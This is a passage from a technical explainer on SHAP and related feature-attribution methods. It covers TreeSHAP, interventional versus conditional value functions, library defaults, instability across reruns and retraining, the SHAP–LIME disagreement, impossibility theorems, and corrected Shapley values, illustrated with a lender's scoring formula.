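TreeSHAP avoids the exponential running time for models built from decision trees. A set of known features affects a tree's output only through the leaves that a case can reach, so the algorithm can go down the tree while tracking how sets of each size would divide at the branches, instead of running the model separately for each set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a running time proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves and a depth of D. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, T·L·D² is 400,000, whether the table has 20 columns or 200.

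TreeSHAP can compute interventional SHAP from background data, or it can run in a path-dependent mode that needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this mode follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went down each. The result depends on how the tree is arranged, so although it resembles a conditional expectation, it isn't always one.

The lender's formula can be written as a tree that asks about the job first and the payment record second, or the other way round. Both trees give every applicant the same score. With the 100 past applicants described above as training data, the attributions are:

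| Method | Steady job | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the job first | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about the record first | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Interventional, either tree | 11 | 21 |

In the job-first tree, knowing the job changes the weights at the later split on the payment record, but knowing the record can't change the weights at the job split, which comes first. The path-dependent values therefore mix conditional and interventional reasoning in proportions determined by the tree's layout. They are still exact Shapley values, but for an unusual choice of v(S).

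### Two answers for correlated features

Interventional and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent, so their supporters disagree about correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model outputs the value of B and ignores C, which is an exact copy of B in the data. Both features equal 1 in half of the rows, and the prediction to explain is for a row where B = C = 1.

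| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when C alone is known. The interventional version draws B at random, so the expected output stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, C = 1 implies B = 1, so the expected output is 1. Interventional SHAP therefore attributes 0.5 to B and 0 to C. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.25 to each, although the model never uses C.

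As Janzing and colleagues explain, the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing applies to the value function the analyst constructs, not to the model itself. Under the conditional version, C adds information about B, so it can get credit without breaking the rule, even though the model doesn't use C.

**True to the model.** Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version is right. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The real characteristics may cause one another, but the entries cause the output directly, and anyone can change one entry without changing the others. To find the effect of setting some entries, one should therefore draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the entries that were set. Unlike causal versions of SHAP, this requires no theory of how the characteristics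 are related in the world. On this view, the step that Lundberg and Lee introduced as an approximation was the correct definition, and better estimates of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the interventional and conditional versions on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable because their model was linear on the scale they measured, and for a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change that results from setting a feature to its average. The experiment does show how much less applicants would reduce their predicted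 risk by following the conditional ranking, which can lead them to change features that have no effect on the score.

**True to the data.** Chen and colleagues also describe a purpose for which conditional SHAP did better. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who wants to know about all the promising ones and not just those the model picked. However, Chen and colleagues found that elastic net regression spreads credit over correlated genes by itself, so part of the advantage came from the choice of model.

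Conditional attributions may also help reveal indirect discrimination, because a model can depend on a sensitive characteristic through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features, conditional SHAP assigned it importance and the importance of the others fell. So the attributions depend partly on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

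### Inputs that can't occur

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example with the copied feature, it uses B = 1 with C = 0, a combination that never occurs. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues consider this way of filling in absent features sensible only when the features are uncorrelated (*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, 2023).

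The impossible inputs do no harm in that example because the model ignores C, but they can greatly affect the attributions for other models. Suppose another model outputs B + 10·B·(1 − C). Since B and C are always equal in the data, the extra term is always zero, and both models agree on every real case. But at B = 1 and C = 0, the second model outputs 11. For the same case as before, interventional SHAP now gives 3 to B and −2.5 to C, although the real outputs are always 0 or 1. Training data don't limit what a model does with combinations missing from them, so attributions like these can reflect behaviour that nobody intended or tested.

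Whether this counts as an error depends on whether such inputs could reach the model. If a faulty sensor or a dishonest applicant could produce B = 1 with C = 0, the output of 11 is a danger, and an explanation that reflects it is useful. If the combination is impossible, the attributions of 3 and −2.5 describe irrelevant behavior.

Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature for both models because it uses only combinations of feature values that occur. It therefore can't distinguish a model that uses B from one that uses C, such as a retrained version. An auditor can't determine from it whether a lender's formula uses a prohibited feature.

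The conditional version also requires estimating how the absent features are distributed given every possible set of known ones. With many features, few or no past cases may match the applicant on all the known ones. Chen and colleagues list several ways to model the distribution instead, including a normal distribution and a neural network trained to fill in the absent features. Errors in that added model then become errors in the explanation of the original model.

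Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, but they recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI systems. That advice is sound for explaining why a particular model produced a particular score. Anyone who wants to learn about the world from the data has reason to prefer the conditional version.

### What the SHAP library does by default

For tree models, SHAP defaults to the interventional version when the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent version otherwise. The developers added this "auto" setting in version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) already describes the interventional algorithm as the default whenever users provide a reference dataset.

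For other models, KernelSHAP requires a background dataset and fills in absent features from it, which makes it interventional. The library's standard tool for filling in tables does the same, using at most 100 background rows unless the user asks for more. Users can instead choose a separate option that fills in absent values from correlated features that are present.

The shapiq library, which also produces Shapley-based explanations, uses the path-dependent mode for trees unless the user selects the interventional one. The R package shapr, which Asashiba and colleagues mention, estimates conditional SHAP. Two analysts using the default settings of different libraries can therefore report different attributions for the same prediction and both call them SHAP.

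SHAP values can also differ in their units. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree models, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no. An attribution of +1 on this scale would raise a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. The SHAP library can explain probabilities directly, but for tree models only in the interventional version.

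## Do the attributions stay the same when nothing important has changed?

Attributions can change even when the applicant, the decision and the model's accuracy stay the same. Some of this variation is sampling noise, because SHAP and LIME usually estimate attributions from random samples. Larger samples bring repeated estimates closer together. The rest is ambiguity. Several models, ways of coding the data or explanation methods may be equally defensible and still give different attributions, even when computed exactly.

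| Change | What stays the same | Do more samples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the explanation software | Model, case and settings | Yes |
| Recoding a feature, such as grouping ages | Trained model and people | No |
| Retraining the model | Data and training procedure | No |
| Switching from SHAP to LIME | Model and case | No |

### Rerunning the explanation

Analysts often draw KernelSHAP's background rows at random. With all past applicants as the background, the loan applicant's attributions were 11 for the job and 21 for the clean record. With a random 100 of them, the job's attribution would typically be off by about 1.1 points and the record's by about 2.1, so the record would almost always rank first. With ten, the typical errors would be 3.6 and 6.7, and the job would rank first in roughly one run in twenty. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving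 it takes four times as many rows.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect on real data. They kept the model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times for each case, with 100 random background rows per run. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about missed loan payments, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, one about German borrowers and one about diabetes, it differed in only 4.4% and 5.9%.

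The most striking example is a German applicant to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration highest, and another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. For the median German applicant, by contrast, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Using more background rows reduced the disagreement, though it also makes KernelSHAP slower. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed nearly all the disagreement. More disagreement remained on the German data even with all the training rows. Those data have 16 features, so KernelSHAP also had to sample which sets of features to evaluate.

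A common shortcut is to replace the background data with a small number of typical cases found by k-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more alike, but the results often differed from those obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size. The k-means summary defines a different baseline, so an analyst can get highly reproducible attributions for a comparison they didn't intend to make.

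### Recoding a feature

Data engineers often group ages or incomes into ranges for reasons unrelated to explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tests how this affects SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then left the model unchanged. In six versions of the test, software replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before the model received it. The versions used three, five or ten ranges, either equally wide or containing roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people every time, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times.

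Rerunning either method on the original ages also changes the attribution for age. Patel divided the effect of recoding by the typical size of that change, which served as the noise level.

| Age ranges | KernelSHAP: effect ÷ noise | LIME: effect ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
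| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP exceeded its floor in all six versions, but LIME exceeded its own in only two, both with three ranges. LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's from one repeat to the next, which raised its floor, so exceeding it less often doesn't make LIME more reliable. Patel used the same random draws before and after recoding, whereas the floor compares different draws. An effect below the floor can therefore be real, but a user who compared two single LIME runs couldn't tell it from noise.

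KernelSHAP's ratios look large partly because its noise was so small. The median change in age's attribution was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability with three equally wide ranges, and about 0.1 points with ten. The rankings barely changed, with median rank correlations to the original of at least 0.979 (1 means identical), and the top three features typically stayed the same. A reader who only wants a shortlist of reasons would notice no difference, but one who wants to know how much age counted might.

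Recoding age may also have changed something important. With three equally wide ranges, the model treated everyone under about 41 as if they were 29. Patel showed that, for KernelSHAP, recoding gives exactly the same result as rounding the ages of the person and the background people, then explaining the original model. The new attribution can therefore correctly describe a slightly different input.

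The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people in any version. But depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people kept their predicted class while the change in age's SHAP attribution was larger than 95% of the noise measurements. So checking that a model still predicts well after a change in data preparation is not enough to show that its explanations have stayed the same. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so its exact ratios are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

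### Retraining and the Attribution Impossibility

Retraining a model can change the ranking of its features even if the software computes every SHAP value exactly. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are collinear, meaning they carry much of the same information, no ranking of them can have all three of the following properties.

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
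- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose a lender trains a model twice on the same data, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are collinear. Income has the larger attribution in the first model, and the debt-to-income ratio has the larger one in the second.

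1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is income.
2. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for model 2.
3. If the ranking is faithful, it puts the debt ratio first for model 2.
4. It can't do both. Starting with the debt ratio instead leads to the same contradiction with model 1.

Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over many cases, but the same argument works for a single case. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often training produces two models like these.

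There is good reason to expect such pairs from XGBoost and similar packages, which build trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, an early tree splits on whichever looks slightly better in its random sample of the data. That split uses up much of the shared information and leaves later trees less reason to use the other feature. Under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature's attribution is larger by a factor of

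1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. This gives 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, Caraker and colleagues found a factor of only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula greatly exaggerates the gap. But even a small gap decides which feature ranks first.

Random forests build their trees independently, and the factor approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The two attributions are then nearly equal, although which one is larger can still vary.

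The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if they also matter about equally. In data on breast tumours, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. In loan data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age contributed about three times as much.

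### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. The models for each dataset had the same training data and settings and differed only in their seed, which determined the random 80% of rows and 80% of columns that each tree used. The feature rankings depended on the seed in 52 of the datasets, or 68%.

The paper's introduction describes this as a change in the most important feature, but the survey counted changes anywhere in the ranking. A dataset qualified if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had one order in most models and the opposite order in more than 10% of them. Datasets with many features usually contain many correlated pairs, which helps to explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. The survey is good evidence that some part of a SHAP ranking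 often depends on the seed, but it did not measure how often the top feature changes.

The result also depends on randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off row and column sampling, XGBoost produced the same ranking for every seed. The rankings became unstable again when the researchers trained each model on a different 80% of the data, which is closer to what happens when a lender updates its records.

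Another of their experiments separates sampling noise from differences between models. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the tumour data. With 50 background rows, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of runs, and with 200 rows, 4% did. When they explained 20 separately trained networks instead, the figure was 87%, and more sampling would have barely reduced it.

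On their two small datasets, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model usually changed SHAP explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two large ones, each with about 45,000 rows, rerunning SHAP changed the explanations more. An analyst with plenty of data may therefore gain more from a larger background sample than from a more stable model.

Changing the type of model can also change the attributions a lot. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models across 24 datasets in cases where both gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of these comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Rankings were much more similar between models of the same type than between, for example, a tree-based model and a linear one. In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rated a defendant as high-risk,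 but the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

More data would not necessarily close this gap. A linear model of the lender's scores would have to give everyone the same number of points for having a job, but the real formula gives 10 to applicants with missed payments and 30 to those without. Thackshanaramana gives a proof that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists even with unlimited data if the true relationship contains such interactions. However, two models that give the same yes-or-no answer can still produce different scores, so some of the measured difference may arise because SHAP was explaining different scores.

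### A retrained model is a different model

A strong reply to the evidence on retraining is that SHAP explains a particular model, so its attributions may change because retraining has changed the model. In the earlier example, a model used feature B and ignored its exact copy, C. A retrained model could use C instead and give the same output for every real case. Interventional SHAP would then move all the credit from B to C, and both attributions would be correct. Caraker and colleagues accept this point, describing a ranking from a single model as faithful to that model but not replicable.

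The reply is convincing for an applicant who wants to know why the lender's actual model turned them down. It is much less helpful to a researcher who uses a SHAP ranking to decide which measurements predict cancer, because a different measurement might have ranked higher with another seed.

Lenders fall somewhere in between. Caraker and colleagues ran a simulation with five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models they consulted. Each reason was correct for its model, but the lender would have had no better reason than the seed to choose that model over the others. The reply also doesn't justify differences between reruns on the same model.

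Under the theorem, a ranking can survive retraining if we give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models, averages their absolute SHAP values and reports a tie when the data can't separate two features. A lender could then report income and the debt ratio as interchangeable main factors instead of choosing one by chance. But the averages describe what models of this kind tend to learn, and the model that made the decision may have relied almost entirely on one of the two features.

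Averaging may also require more models than the recommended 25. With 25 models, the rate of swaps fell below 1% in simulated data, but it was still 30% for the most unstable pair in the tumour data. That pair's rate fell to zero with 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so they probably had no second set of 50 to compare with.

### Switching between SHAP and LIME

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting results for the same prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

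Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. Agreement varied greatly with the type of data. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. For a classifier of news articles, the rank correlation between KernelSHAP and the other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because they increased the sample sizes until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

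Much of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP arises because they measure different things. LIME gave the loan applicant's job a weight of about 22 and the clean record about 42. SHAP gives the job 15 and the record 0 if the baseline consists of approved applicants, who all have clean records. Both calculations are correct, even though they rank the job and the record in opposite order. LIME measures how the score changes across altered copies of the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with people the lender approved.

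Agreement between SHAP and LIME wouldn't prove that they are right. Amoukou and Brunel showed that SHAP, like LIME, has trouble with models that use different features in different regions of the data. SHAP can credit features that play no part in the prediction, even when the features are independent and the SHAP values are computed exactly.

The choice of method also affects how much retraining seems to matter. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used two datasets to compare explanations across sets of models that performed about equally well. Two models had different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP, but almost never with LIME. On the wine quality data, LIME's top feature was practically always the same across all 27 models.

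LIME's consistency could mean that the models depend on the same feature, or that a simple linear fit hides the differences between them. The paper leans towards the first explanation for the wine data, but also notes that SHAP preserves variation between models that LIME's surrogates tend to lose. Thackshanaramana, however, found that LIME's explanations also varied between types of model. Someone who wanted the steadier method might choose LIME on this evidence and KernelSHAP on Patel's, and would still not know which was more accurate.

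## What can be concluded from an attribution?

An exact SHAP attribution measures only how much the model's output changes when the applicant's value for a feature replaces the baseline value, averaged over the possible orders of replacing the features. The attribution doesn't establish that raising a feature with a positive value would raise the output, or that a feature with a value of zero doesn't matter. Nor does it establish facts about the world, such as what makes borrowers repay. Some readers draw these conclusions, but they can be wrong even when the software computes every attribution exactly.

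### Same attribution, opposite slopes

Suppose a model has a single feature, x, which is 1 for the case we want to explain and 0 for the baseline. Because x is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference between the two outputs.

| Model's output | Attribution of x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
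| −x up to x = 0.5, then x − 1 | 0 | +1 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first, lowers the output of the second and leaves the third unchanged. In the last model, x has an attribution of zero, but a small increase in x changes the output as much as in the first. This is possible because the attribution depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, while the slope at 1 depends only on what the model does close to 1.

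Similarly, in the lender's formula, the loan applicant's clean payment record had an attribution of 0 with approved applicants as the baseline, although the applicant would lose 50 points without it.

LIME estimates a slope when its binning is turned off, but a wide kernel can reverse the slope's sign, as it did for the cubic model.

### The impossibility theorems

A more careful reader might hope to find some cleverer rule for getting the model's behaviour out of the numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models no such rule is reliable. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

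- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to later work.

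The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the baseline lies just outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. A single training row there can be enough. The model family must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

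The proof generalises the table above:

1. Choose any behaviour g for the model near the case, such as falling as the feature rises.
2. Choose any number φ as the attribution.
3. Build a model that follows g near the case and a straight line beyond it. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is g(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
4. Tilt the straight line until that average makes the attribution equal to φ. This has no effect on the model near the case.

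Any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour of the model. A model whose output rises as a feature increases can have the same attribution as one whose output falls, so a reader who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the attributions and decides whether the model is rising or falling, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and sensitivity is the same for the least favourable falling model. The theorem states that

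specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "falling" gives 0 + 1. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better total than 1. This theorem applies to a single attribution from one fixed model, whereas the Attribution Impossibility concerns rankings across retrained models.

### Recourse and spurious features

Two common uses of attributions depend on this kind of inference. The first is recourse, a change that a person could make to their inputs to change the model's decision. The person must at least know whether to raise or lower a feature. The second is checking for spurious features, which a model ought to ignore. For example, a hospital might want to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that their theorem applies to both uses, so neither a positive attribution nor a zero is enough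 to answer these questions without further knowledge of the model.

In one example from medicine, researchers used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be dropped. They took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment changes patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a rule is either in force or not rather than varying continuously, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose that an outcome is 0 with neither of two rules, 1 with either one alone and 0 with both. Each rule adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of zero. Yet if both rules are in force, dropping either one changes the outcome from 0 to 1.

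### Tests on eight datasets

A theorem about the worst-case model does not show how attributions perform on models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables about wines, credit approvals, chess positions, proteins and the ages of shellfish, and three were standard collections of small images. The networks' average accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the seven classification datasets.

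For 20 test cases per dataset, the researchers moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded how each model's output actually changed. They then checked if the attributions could predict whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 cut-offs for each of these two questions.

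In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. On some tabular datasets, the model's gradient, a smoothed version of it and LIME did much better. On images, every method was near chance. The researchers plot true positives against false positives but don't give a summary number for each method.

The recourse test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because it assumed that raising a feature with a high attribution would help. That rule fails even for a linear model. If a feature has a weight of −3 and the applicant is 2 units below average, the attribution is +6, but raising the feature lowers the output. When applicants are spread evenly above and below the average, the rule is right only half the time. A reader who knew the average could recover the weight by dividing 6 by −2, so some of SHAP's poor performance probably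 comes from the rule rather than from a lack of information in the attributions. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, so that no case lay below it. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published studies use it, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice.

LIME's better results also need careful interpretation. The experiment used a version without bins that sampled from a narrow region around the case, so it was much more local than the software's default. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, whereas LIME's users normally work with patches of pixels.

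### How far the result reaches

The main theorem shows that attributions come with no guarantee, not that they are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x. If n = 2, the case is at x = 1, and the baseline has x averaging 0 and x² averaging 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. For baselines of this sort, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases. These curves are far simpler than a neural network, so complexity alone doesn't explain the errors.

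The inference can be valid if the reader knows more about the model, as in the linear example. For an additive model, in which features don't interact, a reader can compare attributions across cases. In the second row of the table above, the attribution is 1.1 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1, so the output must fall between those two points. If a lender requires that a higher income never lower the score, it knows the direction of the effect without any explanation method.

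We have the least of this knowledge about the models that most need explaining. Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the mathematical analyses of LIME, made this point about SHAP. Extended Shapley values provably recover an additive model, even one with interactions, as long as the explanation has a separate term for every interaction. But a deep network with many features has an enormous number of possible interactions, and ordinary SHAP averages over all of them, so the proof does little to establish what a single attribution means.

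All of this assumes that nobody is trying to mislead, but someone can build a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and answering it by running the model on suitable inputs. For example, a person with no job and some missed payments scores 20 and needs 50 for approval. Compared with approved applicants, SHAP attributes −10 points to the lack of a job and −35 to the missed payments. It is more useful to run the formula twice, changing one input each time. With a job but the same missed payments, the person would score 30. With a clean payment record but still no job, they would score 50, enough for approval. The clean record therefore adds 30 points. SHAP's figure is 35 because it also averages in comparisons with people who have jobs.

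For a continuous feature, answering the question takes more than one run of the model. Suppose that the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its present value over at least a fifth of that range, because the feature has to move by at least 0.01 for the output to change by that much. Eleven random queries within the range would then detect a change at least 91% of the time. If the feature has no effect, none of the queries will show a change.

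The number of model runs needed rises exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that answering the same kind of question for ten features would take roughly 20,000 runs, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. KernelSHAP with ten features and 100 background rows runs the model about 100,000 times for each case. Anyone with enough compute for KernelSHAP therefore often has enough to test the model directly.

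Queries require a known bound on how fast the model's output can change, and they show only how the model responds to different entries on a form. They don't show whether an applicant could feasibly make a change. Determining whether finding a job would also improve the applicant's payment record would take a causal graph of the inputs.

### Features that can't affect the prediction

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a related criticism, judging SHAP by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no superfluous members, and irrelevant otherwise. For example, the loan applicant's clean record guarantees a score of at least 50, so the job is irrelevant to the approval, although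 it is relevant to the exact score.

Their main example is a pair of decision trees that a college uses to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Both trees predict one activity for every honours student and zero for other students who don't study arts. For arts students who are not honours students, the first tree predicts four activities if they come from a non-urban household and seven if they come from an urban one, while the second predicts two and three. The case to explain is an honours student from an urban household who studies science. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the exact Shapley values.

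| Feature | Relevant to this prediction? | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 | 0.278 |
| Urban household | No | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Studies science | No | −0.500 | −0.222 |

In the first tree, honours status is the only feature that matters for this student, but it gets zero, and the other two features share all the credit. With all 12 kinds of student equally common, the average prediction is 1.42. If we learn first that she is an honours student, the average falls to 1. If we already know that she studies science, learning that she is an honours student raises it from 0.5 to 1. Over all the possible orders in which we could learn the features, these rises and falls add up to exactly zero.

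If she switched from science to arts, the model would still predict one activity, although the attribution of −0.5 for studying science might suggest more. There is no limit to the size of such an error. Marques-Silva describes a tree with two features in which the irrelevant one can have any Shapley value, depending on what the tree predicts for other people.

To see how common these problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, apart from the two that always give the same answer. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero value for at least one case. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature got a larger absolute value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that infinitely many functions rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in this way. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*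 (2023) reports examples from standard datasets.

These percentages are shares of functions. Each function has 16 cases and is counted if even one of them is bad. An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value in 1.9% of the functions but, by Marques-Silva's count, in 0.16% of the cases (1,664 of about a million). Trained models are also not a random sample of all possible functions, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often a bank or hospital would run into the problem.

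The calculations are correct, but whether they refute SHAP depends on what one wants it to measure. SHAP compares the student with a baseline that includes people who aren't on the honours programme, and for them the choice of subject matters a great deal. That comparison is reasonable for explaining why her prediction is 1 and not the average of 1.42, but it misleads someone who wants to know what would change her prediction. Marques-Silva accepts that Shapley's theory is sound and blames SHAP's choice of value function.

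### Corrected Shapley values

One remedy is to keep Shapley's rule for dividing credit and replace the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, note that earlier alternatives based on sufficient sets were no longer Shapley values. In the corrected version that Marques-Silva presents,

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

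For both of the college's trees, v(S) is 1 exactly when S includes honours status. Honours status therefore gets 1 and the other two features get 0. Irrelevant features always get 0, because adding one to a set never makes the set sufficient.

This correction solves the problem as Marques-Silva and Huang define it, but it loses a lot of information. Fixing one more feature can never undo a guarantee, so no corrected value is negative, and the explanation can't show which features counted against an applicant. The values also don't measure the size of an effect. In the loan approval, the record would get 1 and the job 0, even though the job is worth 30 points of the applicant's score.

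The corrected values are also hard to compute. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) states that no known algorithm computes them in a time that stays manageable as the number of features grows. A prototype called nuSHAP estimates them instead, and counts a set of features as sufficient if no row contradicts it, checking only the rows in a sample such as the training data. With many features and few rows, a set can easily pass this check by chance, so the logical guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs.

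Marques-Silva compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small iris dataset, 0.37 on census data and practically zero on images of handwritten digits. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also found essentially no correlation between the two sets of scores. Marques-Silva's comparison shows that the choice between the tools matters in practice. It can't establish Marques-Silva's conclusion that SHAP's results are very poor, because the tools use different value functions and would disagree even if both were exact.

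### From the model to the world

Researchers who study customers or patients are usually more interested in those people than in the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% of them treated explanations as evidence about the real outcome and not just about the model's prediction of it, compared with 16.1% in leading journals. The reviewers classified the papers themselves, compared their labels with those of a language model and re-examined the disagreements.

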